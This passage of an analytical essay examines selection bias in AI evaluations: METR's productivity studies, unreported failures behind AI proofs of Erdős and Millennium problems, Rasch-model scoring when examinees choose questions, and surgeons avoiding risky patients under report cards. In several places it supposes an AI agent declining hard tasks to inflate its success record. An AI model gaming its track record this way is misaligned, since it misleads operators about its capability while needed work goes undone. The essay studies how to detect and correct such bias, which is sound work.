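If developers had chosen their tasks after METR randomly assigned AI use, the result could have been less reliable, because the two groups would have contained different work. Something similar happened on a smaller scale, as some developers were less likely to finish a task when METR didn't allow AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

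Suppose that, in each group, five tasks take 2 hours by hand and five take 10, and that AI cuts the time for each task by 20%. The average should be 4.8 hours with AI and 6 without. If the developers without AI abandon two of the long tasks, the average for the eight they finish is 5 hours, and AI appears to save only 4%. METR could correct for this if it knew how long each task should have taken. An outside analyst who writes as TFD believes that METR adjusted for the developers' advance estimates. That adjustment would work for tasks that looked long from the start, but not for those that turned out harder than expected.

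METR noticed other problems that it judged less severe. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long the task had taken. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. Some also attempted different kinds of task when they had an agent. A developer who would never have spent 20 hours on a task doesn't save 18 hours by having AI do it in 2, so the apparent time saved can exceed the value gained.

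### How large the missing speedup might be

METR's conclusion that its estimates are too low depends on developers being right about which tasks AI would speed up most. They may not be, since METR has found developers' estimates of their own speedup to be quite unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) checked this using the public data. Before random assignment, developers had estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. AI reduced completion time by 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, 5% on the others, and 6% across the whole sample.

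So the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which supports METR's view. But the evidence is weak because TFD didn't report the uncertainty of these figures and chose the one-hour cut-off after finding that higher cut-offs made the difference larger.

TFD also made a rough guess that the speedup without selection would be 20%. The calculation assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing. It treats the missing tasks like those in the sample with the larger speedup, and the missing developers like the one who gained most, whose time fell by an estimated 25%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup, and warns that no such calculation can truly correct for selection because nobody has data on the missing tasks.

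METR didn't measure the share of tasks that developers withheld, but it is probably less than half. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, and each may have withheld only a few. METR believes that selection affected a minority of tasks and developers, which would limit the bias. However, AI may save a larger share of the time on withheld tasks than on any that developers submitted. For example, AI saves 90% of the time on a task that takes 2 hours with it and 20 without. If AI saves 6% on submitted tasks and 90% on withheld ones, the average saving is 14% when developers withhold a tenth of their tasks and 23% when they withhold a fifth.

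### Other ways to measure the effect

METR considered six approaches for later work. Each one reduces some kinds of selection, but none removes all the difficulties.

| Approach | How it helps | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Developers have less reason to withhold tasks or stay away | The most enthusiastic users of AI may still refuse |
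| Fixed tasks | Developers can't choose what to submit | The researchers' tasks may not resemble normal work |
| Assigning whole developers to work with or without AI | Developers gain less by withholding particular tasks | More of them may refuse to take part, and the estimates are less precise |
| Data on normal use | Nobody has to give up AI | There is no random comparison group |
| Questionnaires | People can describe tasks that they wouldn't submit | People misjudge their own speedup |
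| Tests of agents working alone | Every agent gets the same tasks | The results don't show how much a person gains from using the agent |

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey that asked separately about speed and value, where value meant what respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable. It also asked how much money respondents would want to give up AI tools. The answers could help METR set the pay for a future experiment, since the developers who would want the most are probably the ones missing from its last experiment.

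METR has since run a pilot with a fixed task, published on November 30 as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). All participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes an AI model, or trains it further for a particular purpose. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

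This design avoids both problems of the earlier experiment, because participants couldn't withhold tasks and nobody had to work without AI. But it measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, not the gain from using AI at all, and a result from one task may not apply to others. Speedups are also easy to measure, so recent models may be unusually good at making programs faster.

In its November update to its time horizons, METR tried to cover more kinds of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models designed new tests for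 AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models came closer to METR's standard than those of a year earlier.

The same article mentions OpenAI's finding that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tests. Anthropic, by contrast, found that Sonnet 4.5 seemed to do better in everyday use than on METR's tests. The difference could come from who chose the tasks. OpenAI's employees may give models tasks that are still too hard for them, while Claude's users mostly bring tasks they expect it to complete. METR's original tests are also selective, because they favour tasks whose results a computer can check, and models have improved most at those.

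## AI solutions to open mathematical problems

AI models solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved in September that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

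A proof that passes Lean's checks is correct, whereas a careless maintainer can merge bad code. These successes are therefore about as well verified as any an agent can have, but their number doesn't show how often attempts succeed.

### Successes without a count of attempts

In the essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) observes that in most public evidence about AI and mathematics, "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that those who announce results often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing power and human help they used, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

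Reporting only successes is the most extreme form of selection, because it happens after the outcome is known. A list of announced proofs has a success rate of 100%, however weak the model is. An agent that declines hard tasks still fails at some of the tasks it accepts, and those failures stay on its record.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from an early version of its Astra model. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, noted that OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, wrote that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each.

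Suppose OpenAI spent $2,000 on every problem it tried and ended up with the same ten proofs whether it tried 20 problems or 1,000. The model's success rate would be 50% and each proof would cost $4,000 if it tried 20, compared with 1% and $200,000 if it tried 1,000.

OpenAI at least described which problems it attempted in the Navier–Stokes effort. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI says it set its model to work on all the open Millennium problems "and a few other high-impact problems". Six Millennium problems were open at the time, and OpenAI announced a solution to one of them.

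### The Erdős problems

Much of the early evidence comes from problems that Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed across more than a thousand papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site listed 1,217 problems by September 2026, 652 of them unsolved.

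The Erdős problems suit AI models because most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where the models have done comparatively well. The collection also gives anyone who wants a success many problems to choose from. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. A few, including the unit distance problem, had been the subject of numerous papers. A count of solved Erdős problems gives both kinds the same weight.

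Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven counted failures early on, in a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in January 2026 that the database showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, with the successes concentrated among the easier problems. The models behind that figure are now nearly a year old.

The same month, a Google DeepMind team reported running its Gemini model on 700 conjectures marked "open" on Bloom's site. The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, a success rate of 0.6% for new solutions, or 1.9% if finding an old one counts. The difference matters because the "open" label was often wrong. On Christmas Day 2025, the student Kevin Barreto announced what he and Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved by AI alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled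 it himself in 1977.

### Three task lists fixed in advance

An evaluator can rule out selective reporting by fixing the list of problems before any model starts and publishing every outcome. At least three projects have done this. Tsoukalas and colleagues, another Google DeepMind team, ran an agent on every Erdős statement then available in an open-source Lean library. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, a project led by mathematicians, which set ten research problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built FrontierMath Erdős from 68 problems that Bloom picked.

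| Project | How it chose the problems | Who attempted them | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | Every Erdős statement in the library | One agent, at a few hundred dollars per problem | 9 of 353 (2.5%) |
| First Proof, second round | Results their authors had proved but not published | Four systems, each with 24 hours for all ten | 7 of 10, by at least one system |
| FrontierMath Erdős | The most interesting and difficult of 652 open problems | Five models, with one attempt and $300 per problem | 2 of 68 (3%) by GPT-6 Astra, none by the others |

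None of these is the success rate on open problems in general. The first list contains whatever contributors to the library happened to write in Lean, including parts of problems and variants of different strength. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine solved statements belong to seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved only four. Of the other three, whether the agent resolved the first depends on how the word "density" is read, it solved two of the three parts of the second, and it settled only a variant of the third. So the 2.5% is a rate per statement, and the rate per problem could be different.

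First Proof's problems weren't open in the usual sense, because the mathematicians who had encountered them in their research already had proofs, which were at most eight pages long and had never appeared online. Open problems may not have such short proofs, so First Proof's problems are probably easier than open problems in general.

Screening made First Proof harder. The contributors first tried their problems on several AI models for up to 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the ten on the final list. First Proof dropped two other candidates because AI responses showed that these problems followed quickly from published work. If it had kept those two and counted them as solved, the result would have been 9 of 12 (75%) instead of 7 of 10 (70%).

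The score of seven out of ten also combines the results of four systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) stresses that it counts a problem as solved if at least one of the four got a passing grade. This can raise the score a lot. If each system had an independent 26% chance of solving each problem, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time. The real systems had higher success rates, and their successes overlapped more. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper about one of the four, reports that this system solved six of the ten problems.

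For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom selected problems whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. He describes the choice as personal and subjective, and it leans towards his own interests. For example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

The models also had to write their solutions in Lean, which can take far more work than finding the argument. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but according to Epoch AI, a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. In some of the 66 failures, GPT-6 Astra could therefore have had the right idea but run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

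### One model, 3% and 70%

GPT-6 Astra also took the third round of First Proof's test and answered seven of ten problems correctly, according to results published in October (First Proof, 2026). A pre-release version had solved 3% of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős. The runs cost less than $4 per problem on First Proof and up to $300 per problem on FrontierMath Erdős, so a larger budget can't explain the higher score. Most of the gap must come from the problems and from what counted as a solution. First Proof's experts accepted ordinary written proofs of results they knew to be true, while Epoch required proofs in Lean.

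An evaluator who picks the hardest tasks biases a success rate downwards, just as an agent that avoids them biases it upwards. GPT-6 Astra's 3% success rate on the problems Bloom chose is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest of Bloom's site, as the worst-case bounds from the 100-task example show. Its success rate on all 652 open problems would be 0.3% if it failed at every problem Bloom left out, and 90% if it solved them all.

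It seems reasonable to assume that the problems Bloom left out are, on average, no harder for the model than the ones he chose. That assumption raises the lower bound to about 3% and leaves the upper bound at 90%. Epoch could narrow the range just by adding a random sample of the other problems, though someone would first have to write many of them in Lean.

Even for the chosen problems, GPT-6 Astra's 2 solutions out of 68 are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Treating the 68 as a random sample of equally difficult problems gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 10%, and the four models that solved none could have true rates of up to about 5%. GPT-6 Astra solved the same two problems every time Epoch reran it on them, so its lead over those models is probably not luck, though a gap of two problems easily could be.

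### Budgets and repeated attempts

A success rate also depends on how much a model may spend and how often it may try. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q = 1/3, the chance of at least one success is 33% with one attempt and 70% with three. Reporting the solution without the number of attempts makes the 70% chance look like certainty.

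Adamczewski and Bloom published unusually complete data on AI attempts at open mathematical problems. Besides the official run, Epoch made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, and reported how many failed.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
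| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

With more money and attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems (7%), three more than in the official run (3%). Two to five attempts at most of the others produced no solution, so it doesn't seem that the model has the same small chance of solving each problem and would eventually solve them all with enough attempts. It could solve two of the problems reliably, three some of the time and the rest rarely if ever.

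The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost $1,586 in total, or about $317 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or over $44,000 per solution. If a company announced the five proofs and reported only the cost of those successful attempts, its figure would be accurate but would understate the full cost by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's prices when Epoch tested it, so Epoch calculated costs using an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to more than $540. In that run, the model disproved problem 1, which Erdős first posed in 1931, for $405. Epoch excluded the result from the official score because it was over budget. Including it would have raised the score from 3% to 4%.

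In First Proof's third round, GPT-6 Astra on its own attempted all ten problems for $36 and solved seven. ProofCouncil, a program that calls the same model many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much. But a system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none, even though it cost about $2,000.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. An operator who can afford only one agent for an afternoon can't infer much from that success.

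First Proof also changed its scoring in the third round, so that a wrong solution could score below zero while a blank page scored zero, according to *From Solvers to Research*. This rewards a system for recognising that it has failed, but a blank still counts as one of the ten problems, so a system can't improve its success rate by skipping the hard ones. Because the problems and the scoring both changed, *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the second and third rounds into one success rate.

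### What developers disclose now

Developers have become somewhat more open about their failures. Google DeepMind's two Erdős studies each gave the number of problems attempted. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) published the company's attempts at all ten problems from First Proof's first round in February. Anthropic supplied one of the five systems in the third round. First Proof ran that round's tests itself and released every solution, referee report and log.

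OpenAI made the largest disclosure on October 6 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It released 722 papers and stated that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The papers form 372 sets of related results, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Counting each set as one success gives a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) contrasts this with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The earlier figure presumably refers to a different set of problems or a different budget.

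The 9% rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, and another 27% solve special cases. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate to about 6%.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If failed attempts took as long, each result took about 32 hours, including the failures. At least one of the most important results, on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, did not come from the standard procedure, so counting it with the others mixes successes from different computing budgets.

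The model may not have succeeded less often on harder problems. The release includes solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models. If the 4,000 attempts produced all 372 results and included all 500 ranked problems, the model solved 18% of the ranked problems and 8% of the rest. Important problems may not be the hardest ones for AI, or OpenAI may have used more computing on them. Readers could tell which from a list of the attempted problems and the computing used on each, but not from the total number of attempts.

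OpenAI's release also included solutions to many of the problems on Bloom's list. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems (25%) as solved by October 29. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, after any number of attempts at any cost, so it isn't a model's score. The 3% from September came from one attempt per problem under a fixed budget.

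As people and models solve the easier problems on a list, the remaining ones are harder on average, so a better model can have a lower success rate. Suppose one model solves 10 of 100 open problems, and a better one then solves 5 of the remaining 90. The better model's success rate is about 6%, compared with 10% for the first, although it might well have solved 15 of the original 100. Epoch avoids this by keeping all 68 problems on its list, but new models may then learn the published solutions during training. Its remedy is to drop the problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining problems will be those that earlier models and mathematicians failed to solve.

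## Difficulty weighting in exams and heart surgery

An agent that solves five hard problems may be more capable than one that solves fifty easy ones, but a plain success rate counts all tasks equally. Difficulty weighting adjusts a score for how hard the attempted tasks were. If it worked perfectly, an agent couldn't improve its score by declining hard tasks, because it would get less credit for the easy ones. Exam boards and health departments have tried this for decades, but candidates and surgeons could often estimate the difficulty of a question or a patient's case more accurately than the formula did.

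### The Rasch model

Item response theory is the branch of statistics that estimates people's ability from their answers to questions. Its simplest and most widely used model is the Rasch model, according to Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*. The model gives each candidate an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that

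log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Solving for the chance of success, p, gives

p = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. METR's 50% time horizon works much like this, with difficulty measured by how long a task takes humans. A candidate's chance depends only on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), so statisticians have to choose a zero point for the scale, usually the average ability.

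The model can compare candidates who answered different questions. Suppose Ana answers ten questions of difficulty −1 and gets eight right, while Ben answers ten of difficulty 1 and gets five right. Ana's log-odds of success are ln(8/2) = 1.39, so her estimated ability is −1 + 1.39 = 0.39. Ben's log-odds are ln(5/5) = 0, so his estimated ability is 1, which is higher than Ana's despite his lower mark. The model predicts that he would get 88% of Ana's questions right and that she would get 35% of his. With only ten answers each, the gap between their estimates could easily be due to chance, but more answers would settle whether it is.

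### When candidates choose their questions

The comparison is fair if an examiner gave Ana and Ben their questions. It can fail if they picked the questions themselves.

Carla, another candidate, faces 20 questions, all of difficulty 0. She has studied half the topics and has an 80% chance of answering each of those questions correctly, but only a 20% chance on each of the others. If she answers the whole exam, she can expect 10 correct answers, which gives an ability of 0. If the rules let her answer any ten questions, she picks the topics she has studied and can expect eight correct answers, which gives an ability of 1.39 under the Rasch model. The difficulty ratings are right for the average candidate, but they don't account for Carla knowing which topics she has studied.

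Marking the blanks as wrong doesn't fix the problem, because Carla would then have 8 out of 20 and an estimated ability of −0.41, which is too low. *Modeling Not-Reached Items in Cognitive Diagnostic Assessments* notes that earlier research found both treatments of missing answers to be biased.

Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, showed that, except in extraordinary circumstances, an examiner can safely ignore unanswered questions only if two conditions hold. After accounting for the recorded answers, candidates' choices must not depend on how they would have answered the questions they left out, and must not depend on their ability. Carla violates the first condition. Stronger candidates would violate the second if they tended to pick harder questions.

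Letting candidates choose questions can also distort the difficulty ratings. In a simulation that Pena and colleagues summarise, Bradlow and Thomas gave 5,000 simulated candidates 50 compulsory questions and had them choose one question from each of 75 pairs. When choices depended on how candidates would have done, the Rasch model made the optional questions look much easier than they were. It also underestimated the difficulty of the compulsory questions.

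### Making students answer everything

An ordinary exam can't test these conditions, because nobody sees how students would have answered the questions they skipped. In *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, Wang, Wainer and Thissen (1993) collected those answers. They asked 213 high school students who took the Advanced Placement chemistry exam to choose among several multiple-choice questions, and then had them answer every question.

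The choices did depend on how well students would have done. Pena and colleagues, who report 225 students, describe a pair of questions in which question 12 was much harder than question 11. About 20% of the students preferred question 12, which hurt them because they did far better on question 11. The students who chose question 11 did better on both questions than the others. Other experiments found similar results, which suggests that stronger students are better at recognising which question is easier.

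A pattern like this can make a hard question look even harder than it is. In a hypothetical exam, 80 of 100 students choose question 11. They would get question 11 right 80% of the time and question 12 right 40%. The other 20 students choose question 12, and they would get question 11 right 60% of the time and question 12 right 20%.

| | Question 11 | Question 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate among students who chose the question | 80% | 20% |
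| Success rate if all 100 students answered it | 76% | 36% |

An examiner who saw only answers to the questions students chose would overestimate the difficulty of question 12, because mostly weak students had attempted it. A strong student who picked it would then get too much credit.

Wang and the other researchers concluded that an exam can offer a choice of questions and still be fair only if candidates don't need the choice. If candidates' choices are unrelated to how they would have done, an examiner can adjust fairly for the questions chosen, but the candidates gain nothing by choosing.

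Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, accept that an exam can include choice, but only if the examiner also gets answers to the optional questions from candidates who did not select them and who are trying their best. They also conclude that no statistical method can put portfolios on a common scale, since every student may hand in different work. An agent's track record is much more like a portfolio than an exam with a few optional questions. *Spoilt for choice*, from the British exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, advises against letting students choose questions unless there is a very good reason.

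### Using the choices as evidence

Students' choices of exam questions depend partly on their ability, so an examiner can also learn from them. Thissen and Wainer (1992), in *Choosing*, suggest that these choices alone might measure proficiency as reliably as the graded answers.

Culpepper and Balamuta (2015), in *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests*, developed a design that lets candidates choose between questions without losing any answers. In "answer two, choose one", a candidate answers both questions in a pair and then chooses one of them. In their experiment, payments encouraged people to choose questions that suited their ability, and the choices were about as informative about ability as the answers. An agent could similarly draft solutions to two tasks and then say which one it would rather submit. That doubles the work, but the operator sees how the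 agent would have done on the task it passed over.

Without answers to the questions candidates skipped, statisticians have to model how candidates choose. Pena and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Liu and Wang that estimates how likely each combination of questions is. If candidates may pick any 20 of 50 questions, there are about 47 trillion combinations, and fitting the model would require more than 900 trillion candidates. Pena and colleagues' own model instead estimates difficulty partly from which questions candidates tend to choose together. In a test on 1,000 simulated candidates, it recovered difficulties much better than the standard Rasch model. However, the simulated choices followed simple rules, and an agent's reasons for declining a task are unlikely to be as simple.

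### Death rates of heart surgeons

Surgeons have more at stake in choosing their cases than students do. In December 1990, New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked arteries. It later added the rates of individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published rates for both in November 1992. These "report cards" adjusted for how sick the patients were. A formula estimated each patient's risk of death from their age, other illnesses and similar information, and the adjusted rate was

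adjusted death rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × state average

A surgeon with twice as many deaths as the formula predicted would have an adjusted death rate twice the state average, whether the patients were healthy or very ill.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, explain that surgeons might still avoid some patients, mainly because a doctor usually has more information about a patient than any database contains. Suppose the formula predicts that 4% of patients with diabetes will die, but the surgeon can tell that half of them have a mild form with a 2% risk and half have a severe form with a 6% risk. A surgeon who operates on all of them can expect an adjusted death rate equal to the state average. By taking only the mild cases, the same surgeon can expect half that rate.

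Surgeons might also avoid sick patients even when they have no information beyond what the formula includes. If skill matters most in difficult cases, a weak surgeon with healthy patients will look almost as good as a strong one. And even if the formula is right on average, a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while an equally lucky run brings a much smaller reward.

### Patients who had surgery and patients who could have had it

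To find out whether this happened, Dranove and colleagues used hospital claims from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for the elderly, to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Bypass surgery is usually elective, so surgeons can turn patients down. A heart attack is an emergency, and patients who don't die immediately are generally hospitalised, so doctors have little influence over who is in that group. The heart attack patients therefore correspond to the tasks an agent is offered, though most bypass patients hadn't had a heart attack.

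They measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending in the year before admission.

| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania, 1990 | New York and Pennsylvania, 1994 | Change | Change in all other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass surgery | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% | +0.1% |

Heart attack patients became more expensive at about the same rate everywhere, but the patients who received bypass surgery in the two report-card states were healthier than before. After adjusting for hospital type and other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the report cards lowered the severity of illness among patients receiving bypasses by roughly 4% to 5%.

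Heart attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have bypass surgery, on a base of 13.1%, but all of the extra operations went to less ill patients. Sicker patients were less likely to get angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon. Readmissions for heart failure rose by 2.3 percentage points more among sicker patients than among healthier ones, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points more. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in their first few years.

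Deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point, so someone looking only at bypass operations would have reached the opposite conclusion. Among all heart attack patients, deaths appear to have risen by 0.45 percentage points on a base of 33%, though the evidence for that rise is weak. An agent's recorded success rate can likewise rise while the operator's results get worse, if nobody else does the declined tasks well.

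Some sick patients may have gone to better hospitals. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals in the two states stayed about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were much healthier than before. Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*, regard such matching as a possible benefit of report cards. They also note that several researchers have questioned using the previous year's hospital spending to measure severity. The measure is crude, since treating a broken hip can also be expensive, but the official formula didn't use it, so it could pick up some selection that the formula missed.

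### What doctors said and what other studies found

Burack, Impellizzeri and colleagues (1999), in *Public reporting of surgical mortality*, sent an anonymous survey to all 150 heart surgeons in New York in 1997. According to Shahian and colleagues, 67% acknowledged refusing at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year because of the possible effect on their ratings. Surgeons also reported being more likely to refuse a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose outcome the state didn't publish. The survey relied on surgeons' own accounts of their decisions. Comparing how often an agent declines equally difficult tasks that do and don't count toward its record would show whether it declines tasks to protect that record.

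In Pennsylvania, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the sickest patients, and 59% of cardiologists had more trouble finding surgeons for them.

Records of operations mostly don't show surgeons avoiding high-risk patients. In New York, the number of bypass patients with an expected death rate of at least 7.5% rose 73%, from 804 in 1990 to 1,391 in 1992, while the number of low-risk patients rose 11%. The share of elderly New Yorkers who left the state for bypass surgery fell. In north-west England, patients' expected death rate rose from 3.0% to 3.5% over a period when hospitals and surgeons began disclosing results, while the actual rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%. California's expected rate hardly changed.

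Shahian and colleagues therefore consider the evidence of avoidance in bypass surgery unconvincing. The surveys and the records may both be accurate, because a surgeon who refuses one patient a year has little effect on a state's averages. Most of these studies also measured risk with the information in the databases, so they couldn't detect surgeons choosing the healthier of two patients with the same recorded risk.

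Surgeons use information beyond the formula. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate* reports that 12.8% of patients referred to one unit had no operation, two-thirds of them because surgeons thought the risk was too high. The unit turned down a significant share of patients with low scores on EuroSCORE, a standard European risk formula. The surgeons may well have been right about these patients, and the study doesn't show that they were protecting their ratings.

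Recorded risk can also rise because hospitals change how they fill in the forms. Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2*, cite a study of New York's first report cards in which the recorded share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991, and the share with heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. Hospitals had a reason to exaggerate, since recording more illness raised the number of expected deaths and so lowered their adjusted death rate. People involved with the New York programme attributed the increases mostly to changed definitions and incomplete records in 1989. Under either explanation, some of the 73% increase in high-risk patients could reflect changes in recording rather than sicker patients.

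### Angioplasty and changes to the rules

The evidence of avoidance is much stronger for angioplasty. One study that Shahian and colleagues review compared heart attack patients in New York and Massachusetts, which published results, with those in six nearby states that didn't. The odds of getting angioplasty were 19% lower in the two reporting states. Patients who got angioplasty in those two states had 29% lower odds of dying in hospital, but heart attack patients as a whole had 21% higher odds. Most of the extra deaths were among patients who didn't get angioplasty. As with bypass surgery, the reporting states' results looked good only when patients who didn't have the procedure were left out.

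In 2006 New York stopped counting angioplasty patients in cardiogenic shock, whose damaged hearts cannot pump enough blood. A study summarised in NEJM Journal Watch compared 2002–2005 with 2006–2012, using data on 45,977 heart attack patients with shock in New York and four other states. Shahian and colleagues report that in New York the share who got angioplasty rose from 30.5% to 39.7%, and deaths in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. After adjustment, a shock patient's chance of angioplasty rose by 28% in New York and 9% in the other states. But another study found a larger increase in Michigan than in New York, so the new rule may not explain all of the change.

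The rule removed only 0.25% of New York's angioplasties from the reports in its first three years. Shahian and colleagues suspect it reassured doctors more than it changed their ratings.

Massachusetts instead improved its formula by adding a "compassionate use" category for patients in a coma, on life support or undergoing resuscitation. Of 5,588 patients with shock or a severe type of heart attack, only 96 fell into this category, but 70% of them died, compared with 4.5% of the others. Shock patients had fallen from 2.28% of angioplasties in 2003 to 1.29% in 2005, before the change, and their share rose to 1.7% by 2007.

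A hospital could improve its adjusted rate by classifying a patient under the new compassionate use category, so Massachusetts had experts check every claim. In 2009 they accepted 91 of 128 claims. The state also let hospitals leave out patients of "exceptional risk", and the experts accepted only 7 of the 26 that hospitals submitted.

Health systems still differ in how much they publish about surgical results. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes the United Kingdom as one of the few countries that publish results for named surgeons. The review finds modest improvements in some outcomes, but also a continuing risk that surgeons avoid difficult cases.

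### Why overrated tasks are attractive

Doctors often worried that the formulas underestimated the risk of their sickest patients, but some formulas overestimated it. Shahian and colleagues report on 494,955 bypass patients from 2008 to 2010. In the 20% of hospitals with the highest-risk patients, deaths were 80% of the number the formula predicted. Those hospitals may have been better, or they may have picked the strongest of the very sick. But if the formula overestimated the risk, a surgeon could have improved their risk-adjusted death rate by taking more of the patients that others were avoiding.

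The Rasch model shows how large this effect could be for an agent. If a task's rated difficulty is r and its true difficulty for agents is b, an agent of ability θ succeeds with log-odds θ − b. Anyone who relies on the rating will estimate its ability as

r + (θ − b) = θ + (r − b)

So the estimate is too high by r − b, the amount by which the task is overrated. This is exact if r and b are the same for every attempted task. Otherwise, the average of r − b is a reasonable approximation.

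For example, an operator might rate two kinds of software task at difficulty 1 because both take a person six hours. One is renaming a term throughout 300 files, which has a true difficulty of −1 for agents. The other is tracking down a crash that happens once a week, which has a true difficulty of 3. An agent of ability 1 succeeds at 88% of the renaming tasks and 12% of the crash tasks. If it attempts equal numbers of both, its success rate is 50% and its estimated ability is 1, which is correct. If it attempts only the renaming tasks, its estimated ability is 3.

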